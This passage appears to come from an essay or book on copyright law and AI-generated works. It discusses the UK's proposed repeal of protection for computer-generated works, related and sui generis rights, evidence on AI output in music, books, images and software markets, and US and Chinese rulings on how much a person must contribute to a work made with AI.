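In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. It said it would prefer to remove the protection that section 9(3) gives computer-generated works unless respondents supplied enough evidence of its positive effects. Anyone who had made or paid for something because of that protection therefore had a good reason to say so.

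Of the online respondents who answered the relevant question, 78% opposed keeping the protection. Many said that AI output competes with human work and could flood the market. The result mostly reflects who responded. The government received 11,520 responses, the majority from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many repeated or adapted template letters. Fewer than half of the respondents answered the questions about computer-generated works. Illustrators who compete with image generators have reason to oppose protecting AI-generated images, regardless of how protection affects investment.

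The intended beneficiaries said little, which is more telling. Few AI companies gave detailed views. OpenAI said that removing the protection would not affect it, because it claims no copyright in what its models generate. Some respondents said they did not use the protection or see much value in it. Those who gave figures were often guessing. One creative technology company warned of lost licensing income if AI content made up 20% to 30% of output in industries such as gaming, but the government suspected that the company was partly thinking of AI-assisted works, which would keep their copyright.

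The government later asked how removing the protection would affect each respondent's own organisation. Only 34% answered, but 41% of those, or about one in seven of all respondents, expected a minor or significant negative effect. That share is surprisingly high given how few could describe using the protection. The most common written comment was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better, so some may have feared uncertainty more than lost income. Organisations with something to lose may also have been more likely to answer. Even so, the 78% clearly doesn't represent everyone with a stake in the rule.

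The government also pointed out that the United States and China attract more investment in AI than Britain without having a similar rule. This comparison is weak because both countries are much larger, and because a British right gives nobody much reason to build AI in Britain rather than elsewhere. The right can protect the output of a Californian model against copying in Britain about as well as the output of a London one.

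The government's argument about costs is better. The rule dates from a time when computer-generated works were expensive to produce. They are now so cheap that there may be no fixed cost that producers need copyright to recover. A separate right in databases probably covers much of the weather data that Parliament worried about in 1988.

In March 2026 the UK government concluded that there was minimal evidence that anyone used the protection or that it affected creativity and innovation, and proposed to remove it. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economic assessment it published the same day, covers only the options for AI training, so it does not estimate the effect of removal.

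The government also said it would keep monitoring the protection. Parliament has not repealed section 9(3), and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) describes its removal as likely but deferred. The committee chair Caroline Dinenage complained in a letter dated 13 October, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take. She also asked which department was now in charge, but none of her six questions concerned computer-generated works.

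### What low use can show

For most of the time section 9(3) has been in force, there was very little for it to protect. A computer in 1995 could produce a weather map but not a story that anyone would pay for. The consultation closed in February 2025, little more than two years after chatbots came into wide use, so companies had had little time to build businesses on authorless text or pictures.

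Companies also couldn't rely on the section, because no lawyer could promise that a court would find an authorless work original. In the online survey, 87% of those who answered a question about the legislation's clarity thought it would benefit from being clearer. A clear right might therefore encourage investment even if this uncertain one did not.

Some use of the right would also be invisible. Britain has no copyright register, so a company that relies on section 9(3) to collect a licence fee or deter a copier leaves no public record. Anyone who contributed something creative would claim ordinary copyright first, since it lasts longer, and rely on section 9(3) only if that claim failed.

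But an incentive works only if people expect to benefit from it, and hardly anybody told the government that they had expected anything from section 9(3). The consultation is therefore fairly good evidence that the provision didn't achieve what Lord Young hoped for, but poor evidence about what a clear right would do now. Someone who thinks that every restriction on copying needs a justification could reasonably support repeal on this basis. Repeal would also do little harm if the government is right that almost nobody uses the provision.

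### Rights that reward investment

Several other rights don't require an author because they reward whoever paid for something or produced it. The table compares three of them with section 9(3).

| Right | What it requires | Who owns it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK computer-generated works | An original work with no human author | Whoever made the arrangements | 50 years from creation |
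| UK sound recordings | A recording that isn't a copy of an earlier one | The producer | Usually 70 years from release |
| EU databases | Substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents | The database's maker | 15 years |
| Ukrainian computer-generated output | Output that differs from similar existing things | The user, the developer or others with rights in the system | 25 years from the year after creation |

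British law gives recordings of birdsong and AI-generated music similar protection to a recording of a band. A company that generates 10,000 songs and pays people to find the best one therefore owns the recording of that song in Britain, and would still own it if Parliament repealed section 9(3). But this right covers only the recording, so a singer who performed the same tune would not infringe it. Film copyright is similarly narrow. It did not help Jones's company in *Nova*, because an earlier court had held that only photographic copying infringed it.

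A right like this is close to the protection the song should get under the incentive view, since it stops the cheapest kind of copying and leaves the tune free for others. But it requires no minimum investment, so a recording generated in a minute gets the same long protection as an expensive one.

A related right protects recordings of birdsong, and it works well even though these recordings spread no author's work. This is a counterexample to Sun's argument that related rights can't sensibly apply to AI output. Sun reasons that these rights reward people for spreading an author's work, so we must first settle whether there is such a work.

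Protecting recordings could, however, give producers a reason to replace human performers. In the English text of Ukraine's copyright law on WIPO Lex, a United Nations database, performers and producers each get half of the payments when a commercial recording is played in public. If the recording contains no performance, the producer gets everything. A producer who uses an AI voice instead of a singer would presumably keep the singer's half.

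If Parliament repeals section 9(3), authorless text and pictures will lose protection in Britain, while AI-generated music and video will still be protected as recordings and films. Economists could then check whether British companies start selling fewer authorless pictures relative to music. The effect might be too small to detect, since few companies seem to rely on the section and most of those can sell abroad.

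### The European database right

The EU's database right is a better test than the British rule because databases were already valuable when the right began, and companies had a clear use for it. The EU created the right in 1996 to help its database industry grow. A compiler who has invested substantially in a database can stop others from taking all or a substantial part of its contents, even if the selection shows no creativity. American compilers had no such right, because *Feist* had ended protection for labour alone.

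In 2005 the European Commission, which had proposed the database right, reviewed it and found no proven effect on the production of databases. The right may still have had an effect, because European companies might have produced even fewer databases without it. Many of them could also protect their databases by selling subscriptions whose terms banned copying, much as AI developers charge for access to their models. But a right with the same purpose as section 9(3) didn't produce a visible increase in an industry with high fixed costs and easy copying. People who expect a similar right to increase the supply of AI works, which are much cheaper to produce, should explain why it would do better.

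The database right would rarely cover AI output. In a 2004 dispute over lists of horses and riders in British races, the EU's highest court ruled that money spent on creating data doesn't count towards the required investment. Only the cost of finding existing material, checking it and presenting it counts. By that reasoning, a company with a collection of a million generated stories couldn't count what it spent generating them.

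### Ukraine's right in AI output

Ukraine has gone furthest in creating a right for authorless works. The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024) explains that parliament adopted the right in December 2022 as part of a new copyright law, which calls the protected material "non-original." This wording avoids the British contradiction because the output doesn't have to show an author's personality. Petosevic's *Ukraine Adopts New Copyright Law* gives the term as 25 years, compared with 15 for databases. If a person makes a substantial creative contribution, which can include prompting or editing, ordinary copyright applies instead and lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, according to the legal publisher Chambers.

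The lighthouse story would probably qualify for the 25-year right if it differed enough from existing stories. Ownership is less clear. AIPPI's *Sui Generis* reports that the right can go to the person who initiated the creation or to others with rights in the AI system, such as its developer or a licensee. The user and the developer could both claim the story unless their contract settled who owned it.

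In *Artificial Intelligence and Sui Generis Right* (2021), Mayidanyk argued that only protecting substantial investment could justify the kind of right the bill proposed. The bill did not make clear how much investment was enough. The definition parliament adopted requires the output to differ from similar things, regardless of what it cost to produce, so a story that cost a cent to generate can qualify. Ukraine's protection lasts ten years longer than the EU's protection for databases, even those that cost millions to compile.

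People have used the Ukrainian right, at least a little. The IPKat reports that the country's intellectual property office has registered works containing AI-generated material, including a children's book and a book of poetry with AI-generated illustrations. These registrations show that some publishers or authors thought the right worth claiming, but not that anyone would have left the books unillustrated without it. The law's effect on output will also be very hard to measure, because the law took effect in January 2023, when Ukraine was at war and generative AI had just started to spread.

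### Proposals for shorter and narrower rights

Some respondents to the British consultation wanted to cut the 50-year term to between 2 and 10 years, which they thought would better match the effort that AI output takes. Some also wanted the protection to work like the right in sound recordings. Others wanted to give a share of the rights or the income to the creators whose work had trained the model.

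In the earlier worked example, a right shorter than full copyright covered the cost of the cheaper works, but nobody has determined how many years real ones would need. That number probably differs greatly between a news report, which is stale within a day, and a game that sells for ten years.

Sun proposes a more detailed scheme with two tiers. Output that an AI system generated autonomously would immediately enter the public domain. Output with a human contribution would get a sui generis right. The system's developer would own this right unless the developer transferred it to users. It would last ten years from publication, carry no moral rights and prohibit only word-for-word copying or its equivalent. Whoever published the work would have to label it as AI-generated or else pay a fine and apologize publicly, since they would otherwise be tempted to pass it off as human work and claim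 full copyright.

Protecting works only against verbatim copying would remove much of the burden on later writers. The owner of a million generated stories couldn't accuse a novelist of infringement over a similar plot or scene. But this limit would also make the right easy to evade, because a rival could ask a chatbot to reword a story and sell the new version.

Sun modelled the proposal on a 1984 American law that gives ten years' protection to the layouts of computer chips, which were expensive to design and cheap to copy. That law may not be an encouraging precedent. Sun cites a 1990 article whose title refers to five years without infringement litigation under the law. The article's subtitle suggests that copying had become impractical because chipmakers' manufacturing methods had grown too different, though the law might also have deterred copiers.

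The lighthouse story is also hard to assign to a tier. Sun wrote before chatbots were in general use, and had in mind projects such as *The Next Rembrandt*, whose developers trained a system on 346 paintings and also chose the portrait's subject, a man with facial hair, dark clothes and a hat. A chatbot's developer contributes the system but nothing specific to any one story. If building the system counts as a human contribution, almost no output is autonomous, and developers would own nearly everything their models write. If it doesn't count, the only human contribution to the lighthouse story is one line from a user, whom Sun's scheme doesn't treat as the owner.

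On the incentive view, human contribution is the wrong basis for the two tiers. A novel that an AI system wrote at great expense without human help would get no protection, while a picture that someone guided for two minutes could get ten years. Requiring substantial investment, as the EU does for databases, would fit the purpose of an incentive better. Courts would then have to decide how much investment is substantial, and whether a company that generates 10,000 songs and keeps one may count the cost of the other 9,999.

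## What people make and sell with AI when protection is doubtful

AI-generated works in general don't depend on secure copyright, since people make many of them where protection is missing or uncertain. American law gives no copyright in wholly AI-generated material, and British courts have hardly tested the rule that might protect it. Yet people upload tens of thousands of AI-generated songs a day to a single streaming service, and in 2025 more than half of new ebooks on Amazon contained AI text. It is harder to tell how many more works people would make if copyright were secure, and whether anyone wants the ones they make now.

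### Music: many uploads and few listeners

Deezer, a French streaming service, uses its own software to detect fully AI-generated tracks as they arrive. Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* reports 60,000 such tracks a day in January 2026 (39% of new music) and nearly 75,000 in April (44%). Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that in July they exceeded half of daily uploads for the first time. By October the company was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, according to its spokesman Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

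Customers play very little AI-generated music. It accounts for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those AI streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same proportion held in 2026, genuine plays of AI tracks could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. Typically, a fraudster uploads many tracks and uses bots to play them, to collect a share of the royalties from subscribers' fees. Fraudsters don't need copyright, because nobody wants to copy a song that only bots play. The number of uploads therefore greatly overstates how much unprotected music people make for listeners.

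Deezer also keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, which must reduce how often people hear them. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, 57% had at least one such track. One track is not many in a collection that may contain hundreds, but the result suggests that people listen to some AI music when services don't restrict it.

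### Books: more titles and a modest gain for readers

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They also ran AI-detection software on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books. The software found AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023 and in over 60% of those released during part of 2025.

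Most of the AI books had few readers. AI books averaged 5.9 customer ratings, against 81.9 for the others, partly because they were newer. After adjusting for age and category, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that a book with AI text gets about 61% fewer ratings. Much of this gap exists because less successful authors are more likely to use AI. When the same author wrote books with and without AI, the gap was less than half as large, and it shrank every year from 2023 to 2025.

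The extra releases still gave readers a better choice of new titles outside the 200 most popular in each category each month, but did not improve those top 200. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated in May 2026 that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. The latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain only as modest.

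AI books do better in genre fiction. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, checked the full text of 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, that came out between January 2023 and March 2026. They then matched each novel to its Amazon sales up to 90 days after release:

| Share of text detected as AI | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
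|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

By the second quarter of 2026, novels with more than 25% AI text made up about a fifth of sales. One brought in $643,000 in a year, before Amazon's commission. None of the 14,419 books came with a statement about whether it contained AI text.

### Whether human creators lost work

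Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for harm to authors who don't use AI. They compared how much novels without AI text earned around their release in 2023 and in 2025. Revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres and rose by 35% in the eighth, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, and where AI text appeared last and is least common. This suggests that AI books took sales from human ones, but the genres differ in other ways, and the researchers say their results show only an association.

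They also report that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. This is weaker evidence, because the sample includes only books released since January 2023. It started almost empty and grew every month, while the books already in it got older. Since most books sell best when they are new, revenue per book would probably have fallen even without AI.

Reimers and Waldfogel, on the other hand, found that authors who were publishing before 2023 have since released more books than before, and that their output without AI has held steady. Both findings could be true, since writers may keep writing even if they earn less per book, as musicians kept recording after Napster. On the incentive view, the finding about output matters more for now. But a novelist who has spent two years on a book will probably finish it even if the market has got worse, so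 a drop in output could take several years to appear.

The evidence of displacement is clearer for images. In December 2022 a large stock-image platform, which licenses pictures to businesses and journalists, began to accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, but still barred them for pictures of real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) used the branded categories as a comparison group. Relative to that group, the number of active sellers in the other categories rose by 88%, new images by 78% and sales by 39%. The number of sellers who didn't use AI fell by about 23%. Some of them may have moved into branded images, which would make the loss look larger than it was.

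Illustrators reacted in a similar way on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. In October 2022 the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was good at this style but bad at drawing the same character consistently from panel to panel, so it threatened illustrators much more than comic artists. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found that among people who didn't use AI, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists after the launch. The fall was 14.3% among illustrators who linked to sites where they sold their work, and it was largest for those who drew characters that AI users also favoured.

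Creators may withdraw for reasons other than competition. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Fu, 2026) found that artists on the Chinese platform Lofter became less active after it launched its own image generator. Artists on another platform, which banned AI art, became more active, at least for a while. Some artists may have been protesting Lofter's policy or rewarding the other platform's.

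The results for commissioned art were more encouraging. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studied a Chinese platform after an image generator leaked online. Average prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose, mostly because more people ordered cheap pictures for personal use. Established artists kept most of the market. Customers who commission a picture want somebody to make it to order, unlike a journalist who needs a picture of a petrol station and may not care who made it.

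The earlier worked example suggested that denying copyright to AI works could protect human creators by making AI works less profitable. Sellers on the stock-image platform had little or no copyright in raw AI output, at least in the United States, but still found it worth uploading. The artists who left had full copyright in their own pictures, but this did not protect them against different pictures that served the same purpose.

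### Software and the disputes over AI-written code

AI now writes much of the code that companies sell. Companies that sell programs use copyright to stop people from copying them, while open-source programmers let everyone copy their code but use copyright to impose conditions. "Copyleft" licences, for example, require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same terms. Programmers can't enforce these conditions on AI-written code if nobody owns the copyright in it.

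In March 2026 programmers argued over the licence of chardet, a library that works out how a text file encodes its characters. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had used Anthropic's AI model Claude to rewrite it, and had replaced its copyleft licence with the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because he knew the old code too well for the rewrite to be independent. Blanchard replied that he had started from an empty folder and that a similarity check found almost no overlap.

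Knowing the old code isn't an infringement in itself, though it makes copying easier to prove. If the rewrite was lawful, Pilgrim would lose the condition he had attached to his work, and anyone with a chatbot could get around other copyleft authors' licences in the same way. If it was an infringement, Blanchard would lose the right to distribute his version on the new terms, and companies that avoid copyleft code would lose a library they could build into their products.

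If Claude determined all the new expression and copied none of the old, Blanchard would have no copyright in the new expression under American law either. He would lose very little, because he wanted people to use the library freely, but a programmer who wanted to put AI-written code under a copyleft licence would lose much more.

Later that month Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and sent copyright notices demanding that GitHub take down copies. Boris Cherny, who leads the tool's development, had said that Claude wrote all of his recent contributions to it. If Claude wrote most of the program, Anthropic's copyright may cover only the parts its engineers wrote or creatively arranged. The company stood to lose some of its lead over competitors, but not its main source of income, because customers pay to use the model, which wasn't leaked.

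AI also makes it easier to imitate human-written programs. 404 Media reported (*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, October 2026) that hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial games from the finished programs. Mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had also appeared. A game's owner can still object to reconstructed code that reproduces the original. But copyright doesn't cover what a program does, so a clone with newly written code may not infringe. Protecting AI-written code wouldn't help Adobe or Microsoft against such clones, and would give the clones' makers rights in their code.

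### How people earn without copyright

In *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI*, the cultural economist Towse writes that evidence of copyright acting as a direct incentive is hard to find, even for human creators. In some creative occupations, people normally receive a single payment for all rights, and employees receive a salary. Sellers of AI-generated works can use several methods that don't need copyright.

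One way to make money without relying on protection is to sell a work before anyone copies it. This suits works that go out of date quickly, such as travel guides. Travel had the largest growth of any Amazon category that Reimers and Waldfogel studied, with about nine times as many new titles in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022.

Some human artists on Pixiv already earn money from subscriptions, offering extra pictures for a monthly fee. Some also take commissions, so the customer agrees to pay before there is anything to copy. Both methods depend on attracting attention first. Kim and colleagues found that viewers bookmarked each illustration less often after NovelAI launched, which probably explains part of the larger fall among artists who sell their work.

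Amazon's Kindle Unlimited gives readers access to many books for one fee, so subscribers risk only their time when they try an unknown author. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that human-written novels had a smaller lead over AI ones in genres with more titles in the service.

Secrecy protects software that runs on a company's own servers, because customers see the results but not the code. It can't protect a novel, because people have to read the text to enjoy it, although the author can keep the prompts secret.

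Stock-image platforms sell images under contract and make them convenient to buy. In an example from Goldberg and Lam, a customer pays $30 a month to use ten images, and each seller gets $1 per image. A stranger could copy an image from the customer's website, but buyers want images that others haven't used, so a copy is worth less to them. The platform also rejects images too similar to those it already has, which gives sellers some protection against copying whether or not the law does.

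A brand can bring readers back. Eight books with substantial AI text earned $1.7 million in a year under the most successful author name in the novel study. Trademark law can stop rivals from using a brand, but not from copying an unprotected text and selling it under another name. Human creators may be able to build a brand on being human. Makridis (2026) argues in *Creative Work In The Age Of Generative AI* that if audiences value human-made work, reliable proof of a work's origin becomes economically important. In the Deezer survey, 80% of respondents wanted labels on AI music.

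Finally, a seller can edit the output enough to own the copyright in part of it. Under Amazon's rules, a text still counts as AI-generated after substantial edits, but American copyright can protect those edits. A pirate who reprinted the whole book would copy the edits too, just as Kristen Maaherra copied the arrangement of *The Urantia Book*. Someone could lawfully copy only the unedited passages, and would first have to find out which ones they were.

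### Fashion, cooking and comedy

Some industries relied little on copyright long before AI. In the United States, copyright can cover the print on a dress but usually not its cut, and clothing companies copy one another openly. Kal Raustiala and Christopher Sprigman argued in *The Piracy Paradox* (2006) that copying helps the industry because once cheap copies make a style common, fashionable customers want a new one.

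Copyright does little for chefs, because the wording of a recipe is easy to change. Emmanuelle Fauchart and Eric von Hippel found in 2008 that leading French chefs followed their own rules against copying a colleague's recipe exactly, passing on secrets they were told, and failing to give credit. Comedians can claim copyright in the wording of a joke but hardly ever sue. Dotan Oliar and Christopher Sprigman found, also in 2008, that comedians instead criticised joke thieves and refused to appear on the same bill.

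Chefs and comedians have long kept creating with little legal protection, but AI sellers lack some of their advantages. A restaurant sells a meal and a comedian sells a performance, and nobody can download either. Their rules against copying also work only because people in each trade know one another and care about their reputations. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year. If other writers shunned one of those names, the author could use another.

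Images are more like fashion, because buyers of both want something new. But a fashion house can charge more for its label, while most stock pictures sell at the same price no matter who made them.

### What abundant cheap works leave unanswered

Most of the AI works in these markets were probably cheap to make, and economic models already predicted that people would make such works without copyright. Nobody has counted the expensive ones. A company that decided against spending $5 million on an AI-generated game for fear of copying would not appear in any of this data. There may be few such companies, because a project of that size usually involves enough human work for copyright to protect much of the result.

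Sellers may also believe they have more protection than they do, since most people know little about copyright. Registration is a clue to whether they plan to sue, because an American work has to be registered before a lawsuit over it. Reimers and Waldfogel report about 152,000 registrations of books and similar texts in 2020 and 156,000 in 2024, with no sign of an increase due to AI. Most of the new sellers evidently weren't preparing to sue anyone. But self-published authors often didn't register their books before AI either, so the lack of registrations doesn't show that the new sellers expected no protection.

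Hiding that AI wrote a book can protect it almost as well as copyright. Someone who wants to reprint a successful romance can't tell whether a person wrote it, and if they guess wrong they may have to pay damages. The novels in Chakrabarty's study therefore sold in a market where copiers had good reason to treat every book as protected. Their sales don't show what would happen if everyone knew which books were free to copy.

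Labelled stock images come closer to that situation, but Goldberg and Lam compared a period when the platform barred AI images with one when it allowed them. They didn't compare protected AI images with unprotected ones, which is hard to do because sellers everywhere use the same platforms.

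## Where the line between human and AI authorship falls, and when arbitrariness matters

Most works that people make with AI are partly theirs and partly the machine's, so judges and officials have to decide how much a person must contribute to have a copyright. They settled long ago that a photographer can contribute very little, but they have only begun to settle the question for AI. So far, American officials require more from AI users than from photographers. Wherever the line falls, people who just miss it will complain that it is arbitrary, and sometimes they will be right.

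### How little older tools require

The Supreme Court's decision on the Oscar Wilde portrait, *Burrow-Giles*, rested on the photographer's careful arrangements and left open whether an ordinary photograph would qualify for copyright. Judges later became more willing to protect photographs. In 1921 Learned Hand, then a trial judge in New York, wrote that no photograph, however simple, could escape the personal influence of whoever took it.

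In *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing* (1903), a company that had copied circus posters argued that advertisements were not art. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that lawyers should not make themselves "final judges of the worth of pictorial illustrations," and that even a very modest picture contains something that is one person's alone. Since then, a picture's artistic merit has not affected its claim to copyright.

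In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), the court protected engravings of old paintings because they differed from the originals. Judge Jerome Frank added that a copyist's poor eyesight, or being startled by thunder, might produce a variation that the copyist could adopt and copyright. People who want copyright in AI images often quote this remark, but it wasn't needed to decide the case, since the engravers hadn't been trying to imitate the paintings exactly.

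Working hard with a tool does not always earn a person copyright. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a company spent 80 to 100 hours on each of its digital models of Toyota's cars, but the court denied it copyright because the models only reproduced the cars' shapes.

People who direct others' work also often fail to qualify as authors. In a 1989 case, a woman who told programmers what her employer's software should do was not considered an author of the software. But a man who told a printer in detail how to combine several maps could be the author of the result, because the printer only carried out his instructions. These cases may be better precedents for people who write prompts than the ones about photographs.

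### From *Zarya of the Dawn* to 624 prompts

In 2022 Kristina Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without telling the U.S. Copyright Office that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures. The Office found out from Kashtanova's social media posts. Kashtanova said the pictures had taken hundreds or thousands of prompts, but in February 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one that covers the text and how Kashtanova selected the pictures and arranged them with the words, but not the pictures themselves. According to the legal scholar Friedmann, the Office thought Kashtanova's Photoshop edits might be too minor to qualify for copyright.

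Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. His application to register it with the U.S. Copyright Office didn't mention AI, and the Office learned from the publicity that he had used Midjourney. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he made the picture. He entered text prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney produced four images. He chose one, had Midjourney make variations on it, and picked the variation he liked best. He then touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

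The Office offered to register Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney generated. He refused because he wanted to register the whole picture. He also refused to show the Office his prompts, saying this would be like explaining a magic trick.

The Office argues that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney supplied the expression. It points to a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears, which produced four quite different rabbits, several with their ears up, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. Allen could only accept or reject each image. His 624 attempts show persistence, but the Office found no sign that the first 623 prompts affected what Midjourney did with the last.

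After three refusals, Allen sued in September 2024. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial, and McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* predicted a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) describes the case as still pending on 7 July. Even if Allen wins, he might not get his copyright straight away. The Office argues that a judge can only tell it to reconsider the application, and IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) likewise expects a successful challenge might only force a closer look at the facts.

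### The Copyright Office's 2025 report

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its general position in January 2025. About half of the more than 10,000 comments it had received dealt with whether AI output can have copyright, and the great majority of commenters thought existing law was adequate. The Office agreed, and concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result, at least with the technology then generally available.

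One example in the Copyright Office's report is a long prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt left the cat's breed, pose and expression to the model, which also added a human hand that wasn't requested. The Office compared revising a prompt to rolling the dice again. It looks for control rather than predictability. It accepted that Jackson Pollock couldn't foresee where every drop of paint would land, but noted that he chose the colours, built up the layers and moved his own arm.

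The report describes other ways to qualify. Someone who gives the model their own drawing keeps the copyright in whatever remains recognisable in the output. Someone who creatively arranges AI-generated pictures, as Kashtanova did, or modifies the output can hold copyright in the arrangement or in the modifications, if the modifications are creative enough.

An image called *A Single Piece of American Cheese* tested the rule on arrangement. Kent Keirsey, who ran the AI company Invoke, generated a picture of a woman's face and then had the software replace one region at a time, about 35 times. The Office first refused to register the image, but registered it in January 2025 after Keirsey supplied a time-lapse video of his work. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the generated parts, but not the parts themselves.

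Keirsey got more copyright protection for his 35 edits than Allen got for his 624 prompts. This makes sense if copyright depends on control rather than effort. Keirsey could keep everything he liked and change one region, so each edit built on the last.

The treatment of Elisa Shupe, who used ChatGPT to write a book, is harder to explain. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* reports that her lawyer argued she had adjusted almost every line. The Copyright Office registered her selection and arrangement of the text but not its sentences. If the lawyer was right, many of those sentences should have qualified as modifications. Perhaps the changes were too small, since swapping one word for another isn't usually enough.

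The Office also recommended that Congress not create a new right for AI output. It wasn't convinced that more protection would lead to more works of value, and it shared the concern about a flood of output. Some commenters argued that creators with disabilities need such a right. The Office answered that the law already protects people who use AI as a tool, such as the country singer Randy Travis, who released a song with AI vocals after a stroke damaged his speech. It didn't think other countries' laws put the United States at a disadvantage, and it expected courts to clarify the rules.

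These are reasonable grounds for leaving the law unchanged, although the Office had hardly any data on how a new right would affect what people make.

### China: a generous ruling and a demand for proof

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court upheld a copyright in a picture of a young woman made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The plaintiff, Li, had written the prompts and adjusted the settings until he was satisfied. A blogger, Liu, then used the picture to illustrate a poem, without Li's watermark. The court found that Li's choices reflected his own judgement and taste, and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, or about $70.

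The Beijing court treated as authorship almost exactly what the US Copyright Office describes as supplying ideas. Chinese judges were already fairly generous about what counts as a work. Friedmann describes a 2018 case in which another Beijing court protected the combination of water, music and light in an automated fountain display, whereas the American court in *Kelley* had refused to protect a garden.

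Later Chinese rulings have been less favourable to people who write prompts. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, rejected a claim over AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair. The designer couldn't produce records of how she had made them, and new attempts to generate them gave different results. The Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant for a similar reason, and didn't accept a reconstruction made after the dispute began.

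These rulings are consistent with *Li v. Liu*, because Li could show the court what he had done and the later claimants couldn't. But the rulings make copyright depend on keeping records, which few people do for a picture made in an evening. Allen would have difficulty under the Chinese rule too, unless he changed his mind about showing his prompts.

### A snapshot, 624 prompts and one edit

Suppose a tourist takes one phone photo of a harbour and doesn't edit it. An artist uses 624 prompts, as many as Allen used for his picture, to generate an imaginary harbour. A third person generates a harbour from a one-line prompt and paints a red boat into it by hand.

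| Work | US law | Incentive view | Natural-rights view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-click photograph | Protects the framing and timing, but not the harbour | No need for protection | Very little labour, but a little personality |
| Image from 624 prompts | Protects nothing in the image, according to the Copyright Office | A short right, if the artist needs to recover the cost | A good claim from labour, a disputed one from personality |
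| AI image with one edit | Protects the boat, if it is creative enough | No need for protection | A claim to the boat only |

The tourist's copyright is narrow. In *Harney v. Sony* (2013), a photographer had photographed a girl riding on her father's shoulders, and a film company staged a similar picture. The court held that the pose, the clothes and the church behind them didn't belong to the photographer. Similarly, anyone may stand where the tourist stood and photograph the same boats, but nobody may copy the tourist's picture until 70 years after the tourist dies.

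On the incentive view, this protection achieves nothing, because the tourist wanted a souvenir anyway. The artist has a better case for protection. If each prompt took five minutes, 624 of them would take 52 hours, or $1,300 at $25 an hour. In the earlier worked example, a work in that cost range needed copyright. But Allen made his picture for a competition, and many people make such pictures for fun, so the real cost may be much lower than their hours suggest.

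The natural-rights view gives a less definite answer because its versions lead to different conclusions. Locke's theory favours the artist over the tourist, while Kant would protect no picture. A believer in the personality theory might argue either that the artist's taste guided the whole process or that Midjourney made nearly all the visible choices.

American law therefore gives its strongest protection here to the work that needs it least. This is easier to defend for photographs as a category than for a single photograph. News and wedding photographers depend on being paid, a legislature can't easily separate their pictures from tourists', and a tourist's copyright harms few people because hardly anyone wants the picture. The same defence would work for AI images only if enough of them were expensive to make. In the earlier calculation, that meant at least 27 of every 100 successful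 works.

### The charge of a double standard

Friedmann accuses the Copyright Office of applying two standards while claiming to apply one. In Friedmann's view, the Office expects AI users to have a complete picture in mind and full control over producing it, a standard that painters and photographers seldom meet and don't have to. Friedmann also argues that the Office ignores how an idea becomes expression once someone describes it in enough detail. Allen makes a similar complaint, noting that photographers keep their copyright when luck improves the picture.

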